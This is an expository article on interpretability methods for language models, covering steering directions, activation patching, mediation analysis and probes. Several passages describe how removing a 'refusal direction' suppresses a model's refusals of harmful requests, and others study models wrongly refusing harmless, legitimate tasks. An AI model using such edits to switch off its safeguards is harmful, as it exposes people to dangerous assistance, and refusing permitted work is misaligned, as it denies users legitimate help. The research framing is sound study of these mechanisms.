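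The result does rule out a record that has no effect on later computation. But the researchers derived the "Rugby" direction from its effect on the model's probability of outputting "Rugby", so adding it should make that word more likely whatever sport the model had picked. The spider experiment gives stronger evidence because the model answered "6" rather than "ant".

This problem is most severe for directions that researchers build from the output weights themselves. The last linear layer computes each word's logit as w·h, where w is that word's list of weights and h is the final stream. Suppose a researcher adds αd to h, where d = w(yes) − w(no). Apart from rescaling, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" rises by α times the squared length of d, whatever h is. For example, let w(yes) be (1, 0), w(no) be (0, 1) and h be (0, 3). The logits are 0 for "yes" and 3 for "no". Adding 2 ×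 (1, −1) to h changes them to 2 and 1, so "yes" now has the higher logit. The difference would rise by the same 4 if h came from a request for a recipe or from random noise.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, used such a direction to change the language of a model's replies. They first looked for neurons that responded differently to English and Chinese prompts and whose outputs favoured the words of one language. Ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-4B, or as many as 200 in Qwen2.5-3B, had no effect on which language the model chose.

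They then built a direction from the output weights of five common Chinese characters and five common English words. They added it to the residual stream of Qwen3-4B at layer 20 for each new token, which switched the reply from English to Chinese on 99.1 percent of 580 prompts. A reply counted as a switch only if it was in Chinese, fluent and correct.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different features. The ablation shows that those neurons weren't necessary for the choice of language, and the injection shows that the direction could override that choice. Neither shows that the model normally chooses its language by setting a value along that direction, since Liu and colleagues built the direction from the model's weights rather than from its activity on English and Chinese prompts.

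The injection probably didn't work only by directly raising the logits of Chinese words, though. It worked at layers 9 to 22 and never from layer 24 onwards. If raising those logits were the only mechanism, late injections should have worked too. The layers after the injection may have converted it into a general signal to write Chinese. Or an injection of the same size may have less effect in later layers, where the residual stream is usually larger.

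The strength of the injection is another reason for doubt. The switch set in abruptly at about α = 30. At α = 50, the injection also roughly halved a score for the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so by then it was changing more than the language. The injection worked in only 3 of the 19 models tested, and similar injections failed for mathematics, code and factual recall. To test whether Qwen3-4B uses the direction, a researcher could copy the direction's natural values from Chinese prompts into English ones, and could also remove it from runs on Chinese prompts.

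### Activating a dormant pathway

Even with natural values, patching along a single direction may produce an activation that never occurs in an unedited run, because it combines one part of an activation from one run with the rest from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can create an effect from two directions, neither of which has an effect on its own.

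To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector v, the researcher computes

h′ = h(B) + (p(A) − p(B))v

where p(A) and p(B) are the two activations' values along v. Let the activation have two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network reads it. Later parts do read the second, but it is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B, and let v point halfway between the two coordinates, so v = (1, 1)/√2.

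| Patch from A into B | Activation afterwards | Coordinate that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Along v | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |

The value along v is √2 on prompt A and −√2 on prompt B, so the patch adds 2√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2). The prompts differ in the first coordinate, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second, which is the one that affects the output. If a value of 2 there favours prompt A's answer, v seems to carry the feature that separates the prompts. Yet copying the whole activation from A to B, including its component along v, doesn't change the output. When a partial patch changes the output but the full patch doesn't, the partial result may be misleading.

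Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where GPT-2 small must name the person who receives an object. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to have the right effect when patched, and it seemed to encode the position of the names in the sentence. But Wang and colleagues had already found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem because the matrix that writes their activity back to the residual stream maps many directions to zero, leaving those directions disconnected. Makelov and colleagues also applied their method to the residual stream, where they found a direction for name position that passed further checks on how the model used it.

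They also connected the construction to methods for editing facts. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in a layer's weights, so an edit can make a model state a new fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the old fact.

Researchers disagree about whether such cases are illusions. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues among the counterarguments to recent criticisms of these methods. Makelov and colleagues also describe another way to read the arithmetic, which uses v and the direction perpendicular to it, (−1, 1)/√2, instead of a disconnected and a dormant coordinate. Moving from prompt B to prompt A raises the value along v and lowers the value along the other direction by the same amount. These changes add +2 and −2 to the second coordinate,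 so they cancel. On this description, v carries the feature and affects the output, but the model always offsets its effect.

The two descriptions predict the same result for every possible edit, but differ over whether the patch uncovered a mechanism in the model or created one. Makelov and colleagues favour the second view, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature contains such a direction. They find it implausible that so many layers would each represent the feature twice only to cancel it out.

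### Comparing with untrained networks

A flexible enough search can find an apparent mechanism in a network that has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for it. Such a map may rely too closely on details of the network to work on new inputs, so they also trained maps and tested them on held-out examples.

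They used the naming task again, with Pythia models of several sizes. The hypothesised variable was whether the person who gives the object was the first or the second one named. With a powerful nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map made the test more informative, but it relies on the assumption that networks store their variables linearly, and some may not.

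*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) groups this result with many similar ones, including plausible SAE features and circuits in random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

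The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If B random copies give scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For an intervention, the score could be interchange intervention accuracy, and the researcher would have to repeat the search for a direction or map in every copy.

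*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Words carry much of this information before any layer has processed them, and some of it survives a pass through random layers.

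Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a weak test of an intervention. Activations affect the output in a random network too, so an effect alone shows little about what training produced. A direction that passes this test could still work through a dormant pathway, since the trained weights may contain pathways that random weights lack.

### Late states can pass both tests

A feature that passes the necessity and sufficiency tests, with natural values and good controls, affects the output. It may still be only a later step in producing a result that an earlier state has determined.

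Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the reason with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head's output, the neuron or the input for "Peace" breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. But when a researcher runs the model on random words and restores one component at a time to its clean-run value, only the neuron brings back "Prize". Its clean-run value already reflects the presence of both words, so the head doesn't need to copy "Nobel" again.

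In the rewired toy network from earlier, r also passes both tests, although it only copies the decision d. Likewise, the "Soccer" pattern just before Claude's answer could be where the model picks the sport, or it could relay a choice made at an earlier layer or token.

The extreme case is the residual stream at the last token position after the final layer. Copying all of it from one run into another reproduces the first run's next-token probabilities for any behaviour and any pair of prompts, because the only step left is to convert the stream into logits.

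## How can one tell whether a feature comes before or after the decision?

A late state can pass both the necessity and sufficiency tests, so to tell whether a feature comes before or after the decision, researchers have to measure the decision as well as the output. They can then check whether changes pass from the feature to the decision or the reverse.

### A procedure in five steps

The rewired toy network shows what result to expect from each step. In it, the sum n₂ determines the decision d, the unit r copies d, and the output y copies r. On the input (5, 4, 3), n₂ is 12, and d, r and y are all 1.

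1. Find where the behaviour becomes fixed. In a language model, this means copying in activations from a run with the opposite outcome, one layer and position at a time. Edits to the request's own tokens stop changing the behaviour once later positions have taken in the relevant information. The state that determines the outcome from then on is the candidate for the decision.
2. Change the candidate decision and measure the feature. Setting d to 0 changes r to 0 but leaves n₂ at 12, so r comes after d and n₂ does not.
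3. Change the feature and measure the decision. Setting n₂ to 9 changes d to 0, while setting r to 0 leaves d at 1.
4. Change the feature while holding the decision at its original value, and measure the output. With d held at 1, setting n₂ to 9 leaves y at 1, so n₂ acts only through d. Setting r to 0 still changes y to 0, so r has an effect of its own.
5. Ask the model a second question whose answer depends on the same judgement but not on the usual output words. If a feature only promotes the words of a refusal, it shouldn't change whether the model describes a request as dangerous.

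Finding the decision is the weakest part of the procedure. A researcher who mistook r for the decision would still get consistent results, with d appearing to be an upstream cause, because setting d changes r and setting r doesn't change d. To catch this mistake, the researcher can repeat the steps with earlier states until the candidate begins to vary among inputs that have the same outcome. In the toy network, d is 1 for every sum above 10, but n₂ can be 12 or 15 without changing the behaviour, so n₂ holds evidence for the decision rather than the decision itself. In a real model, the boundary between evidence and decision may be gradual.

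### Total, direct and indirect effects

The central idea of mediation analysis, a method from statistics, is to hold one state fixed while changing another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models. In the earlier umbrella example, the weather has an indirect effect on employees' choices through the forecast and a direct effect that bypasses it.

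For refusal, let h be 1 when a harmfulness feature is high and 0 when it is low. Let D(h) be the decision that results, and let Y(h, D) be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". The effects are

total effect = Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))

direct effect = Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0, D(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))

To measure the direct effect, researchers change the feature but keep the decision that belongs to the harmless request. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the feature as it is and change the decision to D(1), which they can get by saving the decision state from a run on a harmful request and copying it into the run on a harmless one.

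Suppose D simply equals h, and the logit differences are as follows.

| Harmfulness feature | Decision | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

The total effect is 8, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 5. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 6 because the feature adds 3 to the logit difference when the decision is to refuse, but only 1 when it is to comply. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) instead measures the direct effect with the mediator, here the decision, at its new value. That gives a direct effect of 5 − 2 = 3, which adds to the indirect effect of 5 to make 8. Under the definitions that Vig and colleagues use, the parts are guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear models, as *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out. In this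 example, the direct share of the effect could be one eighth or three eighths, depending on whether the researcher held the decision at its old or new value.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities changed to 31.5 and 2.4 percent. This change is the total effect of the edit. They then measured how much of effects like this passed through particular neurons and attention heads. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

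A feature that acts only through the decision has a direct effect of zero. A feature that comes after the decision has no indirect effect through it, because the decision is the same whether the feature is on, D(1), or off, D(0). Both results depend on holding the whole decision fixed. If the model stores its decision along two directions and the researcher freezes only one, part of the indirect effect will look direct.

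### Path patching

The indirect effect combines every route through the decision. To measure one route at a time, researchers use path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on name completion. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes. They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

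A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Writing this out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input, gives

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run, all four copies of x are equal. Changing one copy changes the input along only one route.

For example, let f₀ double its input, and let f₁ subtract 4 and set negative results to zero. The original input is 3 and the altered input is 1.

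| Copy changed to 1 | Route to the output | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14 | |
| x₃ | Through f₀, then f₁ | 10 | −4 |
| x₂ | Through f₁ only | 12 | −2 |
| x₁ | Through f₀ only | 10 | −4 |
| x₀ | Through neither | 12 | −2 |
| All four | | 3 | −11 |

The separate changes add up to −12 instead of −11, because f₁ can't fall below zero when both of its inputs drop together.

A large transformer has too many routes to list, so Wang and colleagues test one sender and one receiver at a time. They first save the activations from the original prompt and from an altered one. Then they rerun the original prompt with the sender's activation taken from the altered run and the other attention heads frozen at their original values, and record the receiver's resulting value. Finally, they run the original prompt again with the receiver set to that value and recompute everything after it.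 In a study of refusal, the sender could be a head that writes harmfulness information at the end of the request, and the receiver could be a head that writes to the refusal direction at a later token.

A researcher can easily leave out routes that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a two-layer transformer repeats phrases from earlier in a text, and found that its routes explained only 28.2 percent of the effect of the heads involved. Adding routes through more first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6 percent.

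### Harmfulness and refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it led models to refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore passed both a necessity test and a sufficiency test. But the researchers found it by comparing harmful requests that models refused with harmless ones that they answered, and these differ in several ways, so the direction could represent the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse it, or the preparation of words such as "Sorry".

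In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens between the two mark the end of the user's turn.

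At each position, Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of refused harmful requests and another of accepted harmless requests. They then checked which cluster the accepted harmful requests and the refused harmless requests were closer to.

| Type of request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
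| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the prompt they group by whether the model will refuse. The earlier position can't receive information from the later one, so the later refusal pattern doesn't cause the harmfulness pattern. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refused harmful instructions much less often without the formatting tokens, which fits the idea that refusal often forms at those tokens.

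The clusters alone don't rule out another explanation, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Activations at the end of the prompt might group by whether the model classifies a request as harmful, even when that classification is wrong. If so, the model accepts some harmful requests because it has by then misclassified them as harmless.

They therefore tried steering the models. The harmfulness direction runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one at the end of the instruction, and they took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In versions of Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3, steering along either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so testing whether a direction was sufficient to cause refusal couldn't distinguish the two.

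The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama2, but this doesn't show that they work independently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) showed that perpendicular directions can interact when researchers intervene on them. For example, if a later neuron is active only when the values along two perpendicular directions are both high, the effect of changing one value depends on the other.

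To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the end of each request. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer to a harmful request was therefore an affirmative word, whereas models usually respond to harmful requests with words of refusal. The table gives the typical results that Zhao and colleagues report.

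| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Along the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Along the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Against the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Along the refusal direction | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal. That would put the judgement before the refusal, because changing the judgement changes whether the model refuses, but pushing the model towards refusal does not change its judgement.

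### What an unchanged "No" can show

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. Steering along it made the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" to the added question. A direction that only promoted refusal words would have favoured "No" in both settings, and one that only promoted agreement would not have caused refusals.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is also a word of refusal. Steering along this direction might have made the cake request seem more harmful, which favours "Certainly", while also promoting "No" directly. If the second effect were stronger, the model would still answer "No" even though its judgement had changed.

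The bomb request suggests that such a direct push exists. Steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". Greater perceived harm can't explain that change. The steering either made a bomb seem harmless, which is hard to believe of a direction that produces refusals, or promoted the word "No" regardless of the request.

Swapping the answer words would help separate the effect of steering on the judgement from its direct push towards "No". Let J be the first effect, counted towards whichever answer means "harmful", and let W be the second. With the original wording, the logit of the "harmful" answer minus that of the other changes by J − W. If "No" meant harmful and "Certainly" meant harmless, it would change by J + W. The average of the two changes is J. Suppose the change is −3 with the original wording and 5 with the swapped wording.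 Then J is 1 and W is 4, so the steering raised the perceived harm even though the logit difference fell with the original wording. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that W is the same under both wordings. Neutral answers, such as the letters A and B, would avoid most of the problem.

The harmfulness result also varies across models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the added-question test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. It flipped 23 percent from Llama-3.1-8B at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the size of the edit and included random directions as a control. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen result.

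### Changing the judgement and changing the refusal

A separate experiment by Reblitz-Richardson came close to the two-way test that the procedure calls for. Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction at a time from the residual stream at layer 16 of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and had the model respond to 100 harmful requests and answer 120 two-choice questions about moral judgement.

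| Direction removed | Requests refused | Moral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74.2% |
| Moral judgement | 74% | 75.8% |
| Refusal | 78% | 75.0% |
| Random (five directions) | 62% each | 73.3% to 75.0% |

Removing the refusal direction changed the model's response to 50 of the 100 requests, and 33 of those changes were towards refusal, so it strongly disturbed the decision. Yet accuracy on the moral questions stayed within the range for random directions. This is good evidence that the model's moral judgements don't depend on that direction at layer 16.

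The other half of the test gave a less clear result. Removing the judgement direction turned 12 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers, which suggests that judgement affects refusal. But accuracy on the moral questions didn't fall, so the edit may not have impaired judgement. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the edit interfered with judgement or removed another direction close to the refusal mechanism.

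A third possibility is that moral judgement and refusal draw separately on shared information, with neither following the other. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests, such as embezzling an employer's funds and managing them honestly. Restricting the swap to 16 directions that carry moral content preserved 66 percent of its effect on the judgement direction but only 24 percent of its effect on the refusal direction. Most of the information that moved refusal therefore lay outside those 16 directions. However, the comparison used only 42 pairs for refusal, and the interval for a closely related difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

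In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75 percent. So the direction carries something that the model also uses for moral judgement, and it can't be just a last step that produces the words, whatever the order is in OLMo.

Refusal also seems to become fixed at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless counterpart, one layer at a time, and measured the change along the refusal direction. In Llama, swaps at layers 8, 12 and 14 lowered the value, but at layer 16 the change was −0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. In OLMo, a swap at layer 16 still lowered it by 0.62.

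However, a decision may be settled against only one direction of change. At layer 16 of Llama, swapping in harmful content still raised the refusal value by 0.142. A researcher who tested only that swap would have concluded that the decision was still open. These figures also measure an internal direction, which may not match the actual replies.

In a reasoning model, the decision can stay open even longer. Reblitz-Richardson inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning an argument that a harmless request was dangerous. The model refused in all seven cases, so the prompt alone had not fixed the decision for those requests.

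### Refusals of harmless requests

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, models refused some harmless requests even though their representations of these requests at the end of the instruction resembled those of other harmless requests. This is evidence against the view that a judgement of harm always comes first and determines the response, because models would then refuse only what they had represented as harmful.

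Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined this kind of error in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model legitimate tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a question about making a toxic gas. In the middle layers, activations clustered mainly by task, and refused examples lay within their task's cluster instead of forming their own. The task clusters were most distinct at layer 12, while the much weaker separation between refused and answered examples peaked later.

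The direction separating wrongly refused requests from answered ones also varied with the task. Its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 at layer 17 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. So similarly worded refusals may have several causes, and a feature's position in the sequence may differ between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

Maskey and colleagues then looked for where the model commits to such a refusal. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from an answered prompt into a refused one. The most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each changed the outcome in only 3 of 49 cases. Their position suggests that these refusals form late in the model, but so few changes are weak evidence. Maskey and colleagues think that many components together produce these refusals.

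*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three stages at which refusal could fail when a model uses software tools. The model may not represent the harm, may not turn that representation into a decision to refuse, or may not express the decision before it acts. Directions that marked harm in ordinary conversation still separated harmful from harmless requests with tools, with AUROCs from 0.758 to 0.913. Much of the information about harm therefore survived, which suggests that any change in refusals came from the later two stages.

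A harm signal can also lie off the causal path to refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Mamba models, which process text without attention. In five of them, probes detected harm from a quantity called the step size with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99, but the paper classifies the step size as a readout rather than the site that controls refusal.

### Why timing doesn't settle the order

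Neuroscientists faced the same problem with choice-related activity, meaning brain activity that varies with an animal's choice even when the stimulus is the same. One explanation is that random variation in sensory neurons pushes the animal towards one choice. Another is that the emerging choice, or a state such as attention that accompanies it, feeds back to the sensory neurons.

In 2009, Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming tested these explanations in monkeys that judged the depth of a visual pattern. The depth signal varied at random during each trial, so they could measure how much the stimulus at each moment influenced the choice. They also recorded from neurons in V2, an early visual area. If variation in these neurons drove the choice, choice-related activity should have been strongest when the stimulus had the most influence. Instead, the influence of the stimulus fell during the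 trial while choice-related activity grew. Nienborg and Cumming concluded that part of the choice-related activity came from feedback, so activity even in an early visual area can result from the choice.

Leor Katz and colleagues reported a different mismatch in 2016. They recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) built up before the choice and predicted it well, as one would expect from neurons that accumulate evidence. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, was only weakly related to the choice. The researchers then temporarily silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT severely impaired the judgements, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect.

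LIP activity came before the monkeys' responses and predicted them, so it looked like a cause. Silencing LIP might have left these responses unchanged because other areas compensated, as backup heads do in a transformer. Katz and colleagues argued against several forms of compensation because the lack of effect was stable over trials and sessions. Silencing LIP did affect the monkeys' eye movements and their choices in a separate task, so the drug was working.

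Researchers who study transformers have one advantage over neuroscientists, because a forward pass runs in one direction. The kind of feedback that Nienborg and Cumming found can therefore arise only once the model processes tokens it has generated.

A feature that comes before the decision can still be a by-product. When a probe first succeeds can also be misleading. In the experiments by Maskey and colleagues, a probe separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly as early as the first layer. They suspect the probe relied on differences in wording between the two sets of prompts, which exist before the model has decided anything.

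Probes can also detect a decision too late. Suppose a feature appears at layer 10 and a probe for the decision first succeeds at layer 20. The feature may still be a consequence of the decision, because the decision could have formed at layer 8 in a representation that the probe doesn't detect.

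## How often do features that predict a behaviour fail to drive it?

No study gives a general rate. Estimating one would require a representative sample of predictive features, but nobody has defined the population to sample. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, because editing a feature can shift a logit without changing any answers, or can change 6 percent of them. The published figures count different things, such as answers to one set of prompts or combinations of model size and training stage, so an average would mean little. Individual experiments can still show that a particular feature predicts a behaviour without driving it, and sometimes why.

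### Probe accuracy and task performance

In an early demonstration in 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on tasks that didn't require certain linguistic properties and found that probes could recover those properties anyway. Similarly, in amnesic probing, a probe's accuracy barely predicted how much removing the property would harm the model's performance.

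A comparison across models gave a similar result. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on each of 32 open models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which others. They also tested the models on BLiMP, a set of nearly identical sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The accuracy of a model's probes did not clearly predict how well the model distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, either overall or for particular kinds of grammar. The study involved no interventions, so the models may still use the syntax that the probes recover, but probe accuracy is not a reliable way to tell which models handle grammar well.

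### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues examined which parts of the truth probe described earlier matter to the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to give wrong answers to statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. The probe read the residual stream at layer 20, at the last token before the answer.

Because an SAE rebuilds an activation h from its features, the probe's score splits approximately into one contribution per feature:

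w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is that feature's activity. The term w·dᵢ is the feature's alignment with the probe. A closely aligned feature contributes little if it is barely active. With an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the score, whereas a feature with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 4 adds 1.2.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features by alignment and again by gradient, which is how much a tiny change in a feature's activity would change the logit of True minus the logit of False. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

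The researchers then ablated 16 features at a time. One set was a learned selection of the features that contributed most to the probe's score, based on both alignment and activity. The table gives averages over five samples of 600 statements.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Ranked high by both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 4.9% |
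| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Projecting out the whole probe direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction does affect the model's answers. But the probe's weights alone don't show which features carry the effect. The 16 features most aligned with the probe produced about a third as many changes as the whole direction. The 16 selected by both alignment and activity produced almost as many, although the two sets shared only 3 features.

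The size of the edit doesn't explain these differences. Ablating the most aligned features removed 13.9 percent of the stream's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the features ranked high on both lists, yet it changed half as many answers. Broken output doesn't explain them either, because the model answered True or False in every case. The advantage of the features on both lists was smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, ablating 28 features from both lists changed 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for 28 features that ranked high only for the probe.

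The experiment is weaker evidence about lying than its prompts suggest. In one sample of 800 statements, the unedited model answered True to 710, so it often failed to reverse the truth as instructed. Ablating the 16 features on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. If the model had been inverting a truth signal, removing that signal should have changed answers in both directions. The features may instead mainly push the model towards answering True. The results also come from a single model, layer, SAE and task.

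### Why observed activations can't settle the matter

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that a score computed only from observed activations and outputs cannot, in general, determine what an edit will do. For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, x and y, and the available prompts give the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The rest of the network might compute x or x + 5y. Both fit every observation, but adding 1 to y changes the output by 0 in the first case and by 5 in the second.

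Researchers with access to a model's weights can use the gradient to distinguish features that drive a behaviour from those that only predict it. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the planned edit to predict the effects of ablating single SAE features in versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When an ablation had any effect, this method predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for linear probes. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Probes can do worse because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, even if the feature acts at earlier tokens.

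In the truth-probe experiment, by contrast, the features with the highest gradients changed only 5.4 percent of answers. The two results are compatible because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, while Guo and colleagues also included the size of the edit, which for an ablation depends on the feature's activity. Ablating a nearly inactive feature changes almost nothing, however sensitive the output is to it.

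### Perfect detection of invented places

Like a single feature, a whole direction can distinguish two kinds of input without controlling how the model responds to them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.0. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

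The researchers compared a direction for detecting invented things with a direction for producing refusals and found a cosine similarity of 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. They built both directions from the model's output weights. The detection direction ran from confident opening words, such as "The" and "Paris", to cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". The refusal direction ran from words such as "Yes" to words such as "No" and "cannot". The language-switching experiment showed that a direction of this kind can promote its words regardless of what the model has computed about the question.

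The choice of words also affects the cosine. Both directions give "I" a positive weight and "The" a negative one, while the weight of "It" is positive in one direction and negative in the other. If all output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. That calculation isn't in the paper, and real output vectors are not perpendicular, but it suggests that the similar values in the four models tested, from 0.12 to 0.20, may come more from the word lists than from anything the models have in common.

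A detector built from average activations avoids this problem. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, about what two unrelated directions would give. Steering along it reduced refusals, so the model made up more answers. Steering along the detection direction built from output words instead lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated this detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, steering along the rotated direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. But they did not compare it with the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80 and 90 percent,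 so the rotation may have contributed little.

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine predicts if a detector can also steer, and concluded that it does not. They found one direction that both detected and controlled whether the model put JSON inside a code block. A detector of the same behaviour built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction, so a low cosine occurs even for behaviour that is easy to steer. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest cosine of the four models, but that was only 0.20, which is still a large angle. The model also refused every question about invented things without any steering.

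### Why the best detector may not steer best

A good probe has to cancel out irrelevant variation, so its direction can differ from the direction in which the concept changes. Suppose one coordinate is the concept's value (0 or 1) plus some noise, and a second coordinate is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the best probe points along (1, −1). The average activations for the two values of the concept differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean difference points along (1, 0).

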